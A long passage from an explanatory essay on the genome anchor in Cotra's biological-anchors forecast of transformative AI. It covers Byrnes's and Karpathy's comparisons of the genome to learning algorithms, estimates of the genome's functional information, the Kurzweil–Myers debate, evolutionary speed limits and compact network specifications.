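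Another reply is that a machine doesn't need the brain's architecture. The space of ordinary neural networks may already contain transformative models, even if none of them resembles a brain. Developments since Lin's review support this. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI has kept improving mostly predictably as developers added computation, without the paradigm change that some critics of the report had expected. The main departure came around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation on a problem before answering. That change was significant, but the underlying kind of network stayed the same.

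This is good evidence against Lin's broader doubt about existing methods. It is weaker support for the genome anchor, because the successful models are ordinary networks, each with a typical number of parameters for its speed. Their success suggests that developers may not need the genome team's machine, but it is no evidence that they could build it.

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns how much undiscovered design the brain contains. The same commenter thought Lin put the chance of a crucial unknown architecture at about 50 percent and Cotra at about 10 percent, and considered even 5 percent generous. In her report, Cotra gave a 10 percent probability that training would take more computation than the evolution anchor allows. She thought 25 percent was defensible but did not see how anyone could defend 50. One of her reasons was that machine learning had made substantial progress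 on tasks like those animals evolved to perform, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used. Lin agreed that the dispute came down to different priors, but replied that people who expect a lot of undiscovered design will be unmoved by the rest of the calculation. She called for more work on estimating how much there is.

Cotra also had a second reading of the genome anchor, which avoids the objection to the mapping. On this reading, the developer trains an ordinary network, and the size of the genome only indicates how much of the training must consist of long trials.

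## Whether the genome corresponds to a model's parameters or to its learning algorithm

In 2020 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had moved into AI safety research, argued that the genome anchor wrongly matches the genome with a model's trained parameters. He didn't dispute that evolution searched over compact genomes, but he argued that an adult brain also contains what its owner has learned since birth, so the size of the genome doesn't limit how much the brain contains. Byrnes thought the genome would be a reasonable guide to how many parameters training has to find if people learned nothing during their lives.

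He proposed matching the genome with the choices engineers make before training, including the network's architecture, learning rule and hyperparameters (settings such as how far each training step moves the parameters). An adult's synapses then correspond to the trained parameters, and a human lifetime to one training run.

Byrnes based this on where the information comes from. A brain starts with a fairly small number of inherited settings and acquires nearly all of its information during a single run of a billion seconds, as experience adjusts a vast number of synapses. An ordinary neural network acquires nearly all of its information during training, over a huge number of very short trials. Engineers sometimes repeat the training with different hyperparameters, but these are few and often understandable.

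| In biology | Byrnes's counterpart | The genome anchor's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | architecture, learning rule and hyperparameters | trained parameters |
| An adult's synapses | trained parameters | what the model learns within a trial |
| One life | one training run | one trial |
| Many lives | several training runs, which engineers adjust in between | one training run |

The genome anchor's entry for synapses is an inference from Cotra's two-stage version of the hypothesis. Byrnes thought the truth was between the two columns but much closer to his. He acknowledged that a comparison based only on synapses leaves out instincts, just as one based only on the genome leaves out learning.

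### Instincts and reading

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that a zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after it is born. He concluded that evolution must have some way of encoding a neural network's parameters in DNA.

Newborn zebras, which can run soon after birth, are a hard case for Byrnes's comparison of the genome to a learning algorithm. A network with an excellent architecture and well-chosen hyperparameters still starts with random parameters, so it can't control a running body until it has been trained. The zebra's genome must therefore supply more than a learning rule, either by setting particular connections or by building ready-made circuits.

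Byrnes later broadened the comparison in a way that allows for this. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compared the genome to all the code for training and running a program that plays Pac-Man. Such code can include routines that work before any training. He thought newborn animals had instincts, some very impressive, but no knowledge in the sense of a web of connected concepts. He also divided the brain into a part that learns and a part that calculates rewards and handles things like heart rate and the fear of big hairy spiders. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls these the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem.

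A newborn zebra's ability to run is consistent with the genome anchor, because evolution's search could have put that ability directly into the parameters. Abilities that appear later may also give the anchor some support. Karpathy thought that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. If so, a newborn's behavior understates what the genome provides.

Reading is harder to reconcile with the genome anchor. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection had little chance to shape a brain circuit for it. If a model's parameters had to contain every finished skill, a parameter set the size of the genome would be the wrong size for a model that can read. In Byrnes's comparison, a person learns to read during the one long training run, along with nearly everything else.

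Cotra replied that she didn't expect the parameters to contain every skill. She pointed out that bees, crows, dogs and other animals learn to do things their ancestors never had to do. For example, people train dogs over several months to guide the blind or find drugs. She took this as evidence that evolution had selected for the ability to learn, which is what she wanted training to find. But the model then has to store what it learns during a trial somewhere other than its parameters, which stay fixed until the trial is over.

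### The genome as the weights of a recurrent network

Byrnes himself suggested that the genome could correspond to the weights (another word for parameters) of a recurrent network, and the synapses to its internal state. A recurrent network processes its input step by step, and its state is a set of numbers that changes at each step while the weights stay the same. A life would then be one long run during which the state accumulates what the model has learned.

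He doubted that ordinary recurrent networks could work this way, because they usually have more weights than numbers in their state. A simple one with n units has n numbers in its state and about n² weights, one for each pair of units. With 750 million weights, its state would have only about 27,000 numbers. The brain has at least 1e14 synapses, so the state would be more than three billion times too small.

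Other designs have much larger states. In a network with fast weights, the state is a table of connection strengths, which the network rewrites as it processes its input. A layer n units wide can have n² numbers in its state, about as many as in one of its ordinary weight matrices. In test-time training, a related method, the state consists of the parameters of a small network that keeps learning while the model is in use. In their simplest forms, both methods make the state roughly as large as the weights, whereas the genome anchor would need a state more than 100,000 times larger than the weights.

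Long contexts can make the state larger still. Most large language models are transformers, which store intermediate results for every token they have processed and use them to process the next one. Patel put this store at about 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B. At two bytes each, the model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the store would outgrow them after about 440,000 tokens and be more than twice their size at a million.

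A smaller transformer reaches this point much sooner, because its weights grow with the square of its width while the store grows only in proportion to the width. For example, a plain transformer with 36 layers, each 1,280 units wide, has about 700 million weights, close to the number of bytes in the genome. It stores

2 × 36 × 1,280 ≈ 92,000 numbers per token,

so its state outgrows its weights after about 8,000 tokens. The state would reach 1e14 numbers, the lower estimate for the brain's synapses, after about 1.1 billion tokens. If a token counts as a word, a person would need about ten years of non-stop reading to get through that much text.

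By then, comparing each new token with all the earlier ones would take about 2e14 FLOP. At three or four tokens a second, this comes to 7e14 FLOP per subjective second, close to Cotra's estimate of 1e15 for the brain. On paper, then, a familiar design can have a genome's worth of parameters, a brain's worth of state, and nearly as much computation per second as a brain. This is a concrete example of the one-stage version that puzzled Filan, because it spends most of its computation on using the state.

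However, the size of the state exaggerates how much the model has learned. The stored numbers are a processed copy of the text, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the 1.1 billion tokens contain at most a little over two gigabytes of information. Counting synapses has a similar problem. Byrnes compared a genome of less than one gigabyte with more than 100 trillion synapses, but later added a correction because synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. He still thought that people learn almost all of their knowledge during their lives.

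A large state is also of little use unless the weights encode a good way of learning. The evidence that training can produce this is much better now than in 2020. Language models can learn from the text in front of them without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. When Cotra wrote her report, GPT-3 could do this mainly with tasks that would take a person less than a minute. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described models as very good at learning and adapting within a context of a million tokens, which is about three days of continuous reading.

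Karpathy thought in-context learning might work by something like gradient descent. He recalled an experiment in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a line and trained it to predict the next value. When they examined the network's weights, they found mechanisms that resembled gradient descent. He also recalled them showing that a network with hand-set weights could carry out gradient descent internally.

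These results resolve much of Byrnes's doubt about the recurrent-network reading, because they show that a network with fixed weights can learn through a changing state, and that the state can be larger than the weights. But Llama 3 70B has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as the genome has bytes, so its success doesn't show that a model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes could do the same. Three days of reading is also far shorter than the genome anchor's five-year trials.

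Byrnes had another reason to doubt that developers would build AI this way. They would have to solve the same problem twice, first with a human-written training method that can build an understanding of the world, and then with a learner inside the model that does so by different means. Instead, he expected them to keep the original training method running while the model was in use. He also expected a learner found by automated search to run slowly. To sort a list, for instance, it might have to use matrix multiplications, which would be far slower than ordinary code. This inefficiency could raise the genome anchor's estimate by increasing the FLOP the model performs per subjective second.

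### How many lifetimes training would take

If a human life corresponds to a whole training run, transformative AI could take far less computation than the genome anchor implies. Byrnes guessed that developers would need 10 to 100 runs to find good hyperparameters. At the lifetime anchor's unadjusted figure of 1e24 FLOP per run, the total is

10 to 100 × 1e24 = 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP.

This is only one or two orders of magnitude above the unadjusted lifetime anchor, and at least 30 million times less than the genome anchor's 3e33 FLOP. Even if each run took 1e28 FLOP, which is the lifetime anchor's final median, 100 runs would take 1e30 FLOP.

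One trial under the genome anchor, a single lifetime, takes about as much compute as one of Byrnes's runs, so the disagreement is mostly about how many are needed. Cotra's median implies 1.7 billion trials, while Byrnes expected at most 100 runs.

Byrnes admitted he had no particular basis for his range. His general reason was that engineers don't search blindly for hyperparameters when a run is expensive. They try settings on smaller models, study what went wrong and extrapolate. He believed OpenAI had trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he lowered his guess to as few as one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller studies.

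He also argued that an automated search couldn't design the learning algorithm if each trial included as much learning as a human childhood. He expected early versions of the learner to need weeks or months per trial, and perhaps more than a year. A search would then get perhaps a few dozen bits of information in a reasonable time, enough to tune a handful of settings but not to design an algorithm from scratch. Cotra's answer would be to run the model much faster than a human.

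The number of runs therefore depends on whether people can write a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Byrnes thought they could. He argued that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but follow fairly simple principles, such as that things seen before will probably appear again. He noted that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm themselves. He also cited the history of flight as support, since the Wright brothers studied soaring birds but didn't breed generations of flying machines.

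Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to write a learner as data-efficient as a person soon, because they had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient. She thought training would have to find such a learner. Language models still need trillions of tokens, as Amodei acknowledged in 2026, so nobody seems to have written the efficient algorithm that Byrnes had in mind. But developers have since made enormous progress with human-written training methods, without a search over billions of simulated lives.

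Byrnes's low estimate also leaves out the cost of discovering the algorithm. His 2021 essay assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that people can understand but haven't yet worked out, and that it differs fundamentally from deep neural networks. He didn't fully believe these assumptions. If they held, he gave at least a 25 percent chance that training would cost less than $10 million once the algorithm was well understood. The assumptions would also explain why Google's PaLM wasn't transformative despite using more than 1e24 FLOP in training, since it didn't use the right algorithm.

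In the same essay, he rejected Cotra's decision to raise the lifetime figure a thousandfold. He thought her comparison with manufactured goods counted the inefficiency of human engineering twice. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, a computer performing 1e15 FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts. Converting the brain's activity into FLOP therefore already made the machine 10,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain. He expected well-written software to need fewer operations than the brain estimate implies, because it could skip the biological details. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine might replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a repeating wave.

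This is a fair criticism of the comparison with manufacturing, but Cotra had other reasons for the increase, including what babies may know from birth. In Byrnes's comparison, engineers would have to write any such knowledge into the code, and they might need many experiments to get it right.

### Pretraining as a stand-in for evolution

Karpathy and Amodei have each offered a comparison for pretraining that falls between the two columns of the table. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Karpathy called it "crappy evolution," meaning a practical way to give a model the built-in knowledge and abilities that later training can start from. He thought developers were imitating what people had put on the internet, not repeating evolution, which he said he wouldn't know how to do.

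Patel objected that evolution doesn't supply much knowledge. He argued that because the genome can't specify every synapse, evolution must have found an algorithm that acquires knowledge during life. This is close to Byrnes's position. Karpathy agreed that the genome must rely on extreme compression and that it encodes learning algorithms. But he thought pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and produces the internal circuits that let it learn in context.

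He suspected that this knowledge was holding models back, because they rely on it too much and struggle with situations unlike anything on the internet. He wanted researchers to remove much of it and keep the methods for solving problems, which he called a cognitive core. Byrnes had argued that the more a model knows at the start of a task, the less it gains from learning during the task, so it is hard to reward both in training. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome has little room for knowledge about the world, so animals that need such knowledge have to learn it. A small parameter count might have the same effect on a model.

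Amodei considered it a real puzzle that a language model is trained on trillions of tokens, far more than any person reads. His tentative explanation was that a model starts with random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has many regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, so pretraining has to make up for some of that missing preparation. He therefore placed pretraining between human evolution and human learning, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. He placed in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

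Byrnes's comparison leaves open why a model needs so much more data than a person if pretraining corresponds to one lifetime of learning. According to Patel, Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than 4,000 lifetimes of 32 years to read. Byrnes could reply that the brain uses a better learning algorithm. On Amodei's explanation, part of the difference may come from what evolution had already put in place, but he offered this as a way of thinking about the problem and didn't estimate how large that part was.

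Patel pressed Amodei on why companies still build so many practice environments for particular software if models can already learn on the job. Amodei answered that the aim was broad generalization, and compared this with the step from GPT-1, which trained on a narrow collection of fiction, to GPT-2, which trained on a wide range of web pages and generalized much better.

Cotra also placed the genome anchor between evolution and lifetime learning, but the training she described differs from pretraining. Pretraining adjusts an ordinary network with many billions of parameters and gives it feedback after every token instead of after several years. The network also learns from text written by people with evolved brains and years of education, so it can copy the results of evolution and lifetime learning without repeating either.

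The amount of computation is very different too. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, training Llama 3 70B took about

6 × 7e10 × 1.5e13 ≈ 6e24 FLOP.

This is about six times the unadjusted lifetime anchor and roughly 500 million times smaller than the genome anchor. Pretraining may replace some of what evolution did, but the compute it requires depends on the size of the network and the amount of text, not on the length of the genome. Among Cotra's hypotheses, it most resembles the short-horizon neural network anchor, which also combines an ordinary number of parameters with rapid feedback.

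## How much information the human genome holds about the brain

Cotra gave the genome anchor 750 million parameters because the human genome would fit into 750 megabytes. She took the storage figure from Wikipedia and thought it was fairly certain. She also thought the amount of information in the genome was a much clearer concept than the computing speed of a brain. That is true if "information" means storage space. But most of the genome probably does nothing, and much of the rest has little to do with the brain, so a smaller number might better indicate how much information a model has to gain from training.

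### From 3 billion letters to 750 megabytes

DNA is a long chain of units that come in four kinds, usually written A, C, G and T. Two bits distinguish four possibilities (00, 01, 10 and 11), so each letter takes two bits to store. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which gives

3e9 × 2 bits = 6e9 bits = 7.5e8 bytes, or 750 megabytes.

The calculation covers one copy of the genome. Most human cells carry two, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that storing the second as a list of differences would take little extra space.

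The genome's storage capacity is 750 megabytes, the most that a text of its length can hold. A random string of 3 billion letters has the same capacity but couldn't produce an animal. The genome's compressed size is the space it takes up after a program removes repetition in a way that allows exact reconstruction. Compressed size is a poor guide to biological importance, because a program can shrink two copies of a useful gene but can't shrink a random string.

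Functional information is the information that selection has put into the genome because it affects survival or reproduction. The part that affects how the brain grows and learns matters most for the genome anchor. Nobody has measured that part directly, so estimates have to start from the functional fraction of the whole genome.

### Estimates of the functional fraction

The best-known high estimate comes from ENCODE, a research consortium that ran many biochemical tests on human cells. About 80 percent of the genome showed activity in at least one test. This activity could be, for example, a cell copying a stretch of DNA into RNA or a protein attaching to it.

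Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, objected that such a total depends on which experiments researchers choose and where they set the threshold for a positive result. They also doubted that a sequence is functional just because cells copy it into RNA, since cells copy long stretches called introns and then cut them out of the RNA.

Researchers looked for signs of selection by aligning the genomes of two mammal species and recording where either had gained or lost letters since their common ancestor. In DNA without a function, these changes accumulate more or less at random, so a statistical model can predict how many long stretches should contain none. The real genomes had far more such stretches than the model predicted, probably because changes there harmed the animals that carried them, and selection removed those changes.

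Rands and colleagues found about 69 million letters of protected DNA when they compared humans with mice, and about 111 million when they compared humans with horses, because the human and horse genomes have diverged less. A comparison can detect only what both species have kept, and DNA gains and loses functions over time. About half of the functional DNA that doesn't code for proteins has gained or lost its function in the last 130 million years. The same turnover would take more than a billion years in protein-coding DNA. By extrapolating to the present, Rands and colleagues estimated that selection now protects 8.2 percent of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 percent. Only 2.2 percent has stayed under selection in both humans and mice since the two lineages split.

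Separate evidence suggests that some of the recently acquired DNA matters. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* identifies regulatory sequences that selection has preserved specifically in primates. Among 141,456 people, the genes these sequences appear to control had fewer disabling mutations than chance would produce.

*Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes a newer, somewhat higher estimate. The Zoonomia consortium compared 240 mammal genomes and found that selection has preserved at least 11.6 percent of the human genome, or 332 million letters. That is about a third more than the 253 million in the 2014 study, which Ponting co-authored. The consortium could identify about a third of the preserved DNA letter by letter. Of the 15.6 million sites it examined where regulatory proteins attach to DNA, 88 percent showed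 no sign of preservation. This helps explain ENCODE's much higher figure, because proteins evidently attach to many places where it makes no difference.

At two bits per letter, 8.2 percent of the genome is about 62 megabytes and 11.6 percent is about 87. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) explains why both conversions are approximate. The paper measures genetic information by how much selection narrows the range of sequences that evolution could have produced. If selection determines the exact letter at a site, the site holds two bits. Functional DNA usually holds less per site, because several sequences can do the same job. For instance, many changes to a gene don't change its protein.

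DNA with no detectable sign of selection may still hold some information. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population with 1,000 sites that each had a tiny effect on one trait. Selection barely changed the odds at any single site, which held 0.088 bits on average, but together the sites held 88 bits. If each of the 2.75 billion letters outside the 8.2 percent held that much, they would add about 30 megabytes. There is no evidence that they do, but the simulation shows that many weak effects could matter.

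### Mice, lungfish and pufferfish

Mice and humans have genomes of nearly the same size. This is true of all placental mammals, according to a reference work on mouse genetics that Cotra cited. Under the genome anchor, a model with a mouse's ability to learn would therefore have the same 750 million parameters as a transformative model. The estimates of training compute would still differ, because a mouse brain performs about a thousandth as many operations per second as a human brain, by Cotra's figures, and mice have shorter generations.

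One explanation is that a human brain needs hardly more design than a mouse brain, because a few genetic changes that let cells divide more times could produce a much larger brain from similar instructions. Another explanation is that the additional design takes up too little space to show in the total. The functional fraction can't show which is right either. According to Ponting, the 240-genome comparison gave estimates of 239 million to 367 million preserved letters for four other mammals, but couldn't show whether the true amounts differ.

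Outside the mammals, genome size is a much worse guide. The South American lungfish has about 91 billion letters of DNA, thirty times as many as a human, and the fern *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, which has no brain, has about 160 billion. Most of the lungfish's extra DNA comes from sequences that copy themselves and spread through the genome, and few would take it to mean that a lungfish contains thirty times as much design as a person. Yet if the lungfish genome set the parameter count and everything else stayed the same, the estimate for transformative AI would rise from 3e33 to about 5e34 FLOP.

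Pufferfish are more informative because their genomes are unusually small. One species has a genome of about 400 million letters, or 100 megabytes of capacity, with roughly as many genes as a human's. That is enough to build a vertebrate with a working brain. A human brain may need more instructions than a fish's, but the 100-megabyte limit is close to the 62 to 87 megabytes from the studies of selection, and it doesn't depend on any method of detecting function.

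### The cell and the womb

To build an animal, a genome needs an egg cell with machinery that can read it and, in mammals, a womb. If biologists recovered the complete DNA of a small dinosaur, they probably couldn't use an ostrich to grow the dinosaur. So perhaps the genome is only half of the code, and the rest is in the body that reads it.

A common reply is that one kind of womb can produce every variety of human being. Children who develop in very similar surroundings differ in ways that depend on their DNA, which suggests that the information is in the genome. This is a good argument about what makes people different, but it's weaker evidence about what they share, because the cell and the womb could supply the same instructions to everyone.

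The womb is an unlikely source of information about the brain's wiring, though. An embryo has to connect particular types of cells in one brain region to particular types in another, and it is hard to see how the womb could transmit such instructions. Some babies born 10 to 15 weeks early also develop normal brains, so the last weeks in the womb aren't essential, although these babies had already spent about six months there.

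The egg cell is a better candidate, since an embryo can't start without its machinery. But the genome encodes nearly all the proteins in that machinery. The egg cell is like a working copy of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. If a compiler is written in its own language, programmers need a working copy to compile it, but the source code still describes it almost completely.

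The developmental mapping plays the role of this cellular machinery, and researchers have to supply that mapping in any case. The objection is a reason to expect this to be hard, but it has little effect on the parameter count. Even if the cell held as much additional information as the whole genome, doubling the parameters would multiply training computation by only about 1.7.

### Kurzweil and Myers

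In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is simpler than many people thought. He put the genome at about 800 million bytes and estimated that lossless compression would reduce it to 50 million, because so much of it is repetitive. He attributed about half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain, and equated it with a million lines of code.

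The compression estimate looks too optimistic. Many repeated sequences are old copies that have since mutated in different ways, and a lossless compressor has to record every difference. Reaching 50 megabytes probably means discarding differences that don't seem to matter, which makes the figure closer to an estimate of functional information. It is plausible as an estimate of that kind, since it is only slightly below the 62 megabytes that the 2014 study implies.

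Kurzweil's division between the brain and the rest of the body is also a guess. Few genes are used in only one organ, and a brain cell uses many of the same genes as a liver cell to produce energy and repair itself. An AI developer wouldn't need a counterpart for those genes. The useful share could therefore be well below half, even though many more than half of all genes are active in the brain.

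The biologist PZ Myers rejected the whole approach in a blog post, which Gizmodo republished as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He denied that the genome encodes the brain's design. In his view, it contains molecular tools and some conditional logic that lets cells respond to their surroundings. The brain then takes shape through interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these.

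Kurzweil answered that he was rebutting the idea that a comparable machine would need trillions of lines of code, and had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that the information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts, because later interactions keep adding information. He compared the genome to an Intel processor. Counting the chip's transistors doesn't reveal how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it, and a perfect copy of the chip wouldn't include the games.

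The comparison works well for what a person learns, because knowledge of French comes from outside the genome just as software comes from outside the chip. Byrnes made much the same point about adult brains.

It works less well for the growth of an embryo. When one cell signals to its neighbour, the result depends on the genome, the egg, the surroundings and chance. A sequence of such steps can produce a very complicated structure without adding any design. Similarly, a program of a few lines can draw a fractal with endless detail, and anyone who has the program can reproduce it. So Kurzweil's argument about the inborn part of the brain was sound, provided that he also counted the machinery that reads the genome.

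Kurzweil also pointed to repetition in the brain itself. He said the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, contains about ten billion copies of a module made up of four types of nerve cell. He thought the cortex had about a billion copies of a more complicated module. Myers agreed that the cortex contains broad arrays of similar elements, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons, a common type of nerve cell, is "as unique as a snowflake". He argued that these differences matter and that the genome doesn't specify them.

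If the genome doesn't specify the differences, however, they don't add to the information it has to encode. Some come from chance, which a developer can imitate with a random number generator. Engineers already start ordinary neural networks with random parameters so that the units don't all learn the same thing. Others come from experience, and a model would also have to acquire those by learning.

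Myers had a stronger case against Kurzweil's forecast that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. The length of a program is a poor guide to how long it will take to discover. Myers expected slow progress in physiology, molecular biology, genetics and the study of development, and saw no way to measure how much remained to be learned. The genome anchor does estimate the compute needed to discover the program, by assuming that training can find it. With Kurzweil's 25 million bytes as the number of parameters, the estimate would still be about 2e32 FLOP.

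### How fast selection can write a genome

Another way to estimate the information in the genome is to calculate how quickly evolution could have added it. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura defined genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. He calculated that it builds up at a rate proportional to the fitness lost while a better variant of a gene replaces a worse one. With his estimate of that loss, a species gains about 0.3 bits per generation. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, this would add up to about 1e8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

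In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky describes a similar argument he made in 2007 about how much information selection can preserve. Mutations damage about one letter in 100 million per generation, and he assumed that each harmful mutation takes one death to remove. If selection can supply only about one bit per generation, it can protect about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes.

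Computer simulations didn't confirm the limit. Some animals carry many more harmful mutations than others, and when one of these animals dies without offspring, its death removes many mutations at once. The 2014 and 2023 estimates of protected DNA, 253 and 332 million letters, are also well above 100 million.

Sexual reproduction greatly changes these calculations because it shuffles genes into new combinations for selection to act on. The physicist David MacKay argued in a 2003 textbook that a population relying on mutation alone gains at most about one bit of information per generation, while one that reproduces sexually can gain roughly the square root of its genome's size, or tens of thousands of bits for the human genome. His model assumed that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the other genes, which critics considered too unrealistic for any living organism.

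Hledík and colleagues derived a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

N is the size of the population. C measures how much fitness varies within it, so it is zero if all animals have the same expected number of offspring. The value of k is 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents, and 1 for asexual reproduction.

The factor N makes this limit far less strict than Kimura's. Earlier calculations treated the outcome of selection as certain. For a new variant to take over in a single generation, only its carriers could breed, and the population would gain just one bit per unit of C. When selection only slightly improves the variant's chances, the population can gain up to N bits per unit of C.

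For an example, they took an effective population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, which is a small amount of variation in fitness. The limit is then

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

In a million generations, the population could gain up to 6e8 bits, or 75 megabytes. That is 10 percent of the genome's capacity, about the share that the studies of selection suggest is functional. Hledík and colleagues thought it unlikely that evolution had ever worked this fast, because strong selection is wasteful and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. But evolution has had far more than a million generations since the first neurons, so its speed is no reason to reject the studies' estimate.

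The example also suggests how much more efficient than natural selection a developer's search would have to be. Selection in the example gains 600 bits from 10,000 animals, or 0.06 bits per life. The genome anchor's stated median allows about 1.7 billion trials for 750 million parameters. If each parameter must store a full byte of information, training must extract about 3.5 bits from every trial, nearly 60 times what selection gains per life. A result of success or failure carries at most one bit. Training would therefore need a finely graded score or feedback during each trial, unless the parameters need much less information than they can hold.

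### Effect on the compute estimate

Because the formula has an exponent of 0.8, counting only 8 percent of the genome lowers training computation by a factor of 7.5, to about 13 percent (0.08^0.8) of its previous value. The table shows the same calculation for the other figures, with one parameter per byte and everything else as in Cotra's stated median.

| Basis for the number of parameters | Megabytes | Training FLOP |
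|---|---|---|
| Full storage capacity, used by Cotra | 750 | 3e33 |
| ENCODE's 80 percent | 600 | 2.5e33 |
| 11.6 percent, reported by Ponting | 87 | 5e32 |
| 8.2 percent, from Rands and colleagues | 62 | 4e32 |
| Half of the 8.2 percent, for the brain | 31 | 2e32 |
| Kurzweil's figure for the brain | 25 | 2e32 |
| Information gained since the Cambrian, from Kimura | 12.5 | 1e32 |

Even the lowest of these estimates is only about 27 times smaller than the original, and Cotra's range for the number of parameters already covers every row. The factor of 7.5 is smaller than the unexplained twelvefold gap between her stated median and the formula's result. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Astral Codex Ten reports, developers would make up that factor in less than two years. A tenfold allowance for cruder human designs would also nearly cancel it.

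It isn't clear that a developer should count only the functional 8 percent of the genome. The formula's constants come from ordinary neural networks, and it counts all their parameters, useful or not. Engineers can often delete a large share of a trained network's parameters with little effect on its performance. Counting only the genome's functional letters therefore doesn't match how the formula counts parameters. The full 750 megabytes may be the fairer comparison, even though most of the genome has no known use.

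## Whether a small set of parameters can specify a large network

Cotra was quite skeptical of the literal interpretation of the genome anchor. Under that interpretation, researchers in 2020 could have designed an architecture for a transformative model with only about 750 million parameters if they had tried for two to five years. Such a model would have to do an extraordinary amount of computation with each parameter.

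### The ratio of computation to parameters

The genome anchor's model performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, which comes to

1e16 ÷ 7.5e8 ≈ 1.3e7 FLOP per parameter per subjective second.

To get the same ratio for ordinary networks, Cotra started from the forward pass, in which the network turns an input into an output. Typical architectures perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. In the simplest kind, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Networks that process images perform more operations per parameter because they apply the same parameters at many positions in the image.

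She then estimated that a model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, fighter pilots react in about a tenth of a second, and a synapse in the brain fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives

1 × 0.1 = 0.1 FLOP per parameter per second at the low end and 100 × 10 = 1,000 at the high end.

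The genome anchor's ratio is about 13,000 times higher than the top of this range. At Cotra's medians, an ordinary network of the same speed has 3e14 parameters and performs about 33 FLOP per second per parameter. The genome anchor's network therefore has 400,000 times fewer parameters. Cotra puts the reduction at more than a million, but her medians imply 400,000.

If each use of a parameter takes two FLOP, the model has to use every parameter nearly seven million times per subjective second, or about two million times for each word it reads. A developer could try to do this by generating a large network's weights from a small set of parameters, or by running a small network repeatedly.

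A high ratio of computation to learned parameters is possible. Cotra's example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its few learned parameters set the relative value of things like a safe king and control of the center, and the system tuned them by analyzing thousands of games between masters. But programmers had written nearly all the rest of the system.

### Cotra's reasons for doubt

Deep Blue illustrates one of Cotra's objections, that designers need to know much more to build a system with so few parameters. Designers of an ordinary neural network build in few assumptions about how a mind works, and training fills in the rest. If a developer removes all but one in 400,000 of the parameters, the fixed part of the design has to supply what the others would have learned. Cotra saw this as a large step from machine learning towards ordinary programming.

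She also argued that if such designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them, because matching the same performance with far fewer parameters would have saved a lot of money on training. Yet nobody was getting impressive results in language, games or image recognition this way. This is good evidence that such designs are hard to find, but only weak evidence that none exist.

Her remaining doubt was whether gradient descent could search a space of compact specifications. Later experiments bear on all three objections.

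### How a small network generates a large one

Suppose a large network has two layers of 1,000 units, with a connection from every unit in one layer to every unit in the other. That makes a million weights. A much smaller network, perhaps with a few hundred parameters, can generate them as follows:

1. Give every unit in the large network a label, such as its layer and its position.
2. Feed the labels of two units into the small network.
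3. Use the small network's output as the weight of the connection between those units.
4. Repeat this for all million pairs.
5. Run the large network on its task and measure the error.
6. Adjust the small network's parameters to reduce the error, and generate the weights again.

Because one small network calculates every weight, the weights form patterns. Units with similar labels tend to get similar connections, and a useful arrangement can recur throughout the network without additional parameters. The small network can't reproduce a million unrelated numbers, so the method works only if some good solution to the task has a regular structure.

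HyperNEAT is an early method for specifying a large network with a small one. As Filan explained it to Cotra, an evolutionary search finds a small network that takes four inputs, the layer and position of each of two neurons, and outputs the weight between them. The search favors networks that produce neat geometric patterns. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, a 2021 paper on compact learning rules, cites 2009 work by Stanley and colleagues as an early example of these pattern-producing networks.

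Filan called HyperNEAT one of his favorite ideas in machine learning, but thought it almost definitely didn't work. Cotra told him she had looked at related attempts, including neural architecture search, and they didn't seem to have worked well either. This was part of why she gave the genome anchor a low weight.

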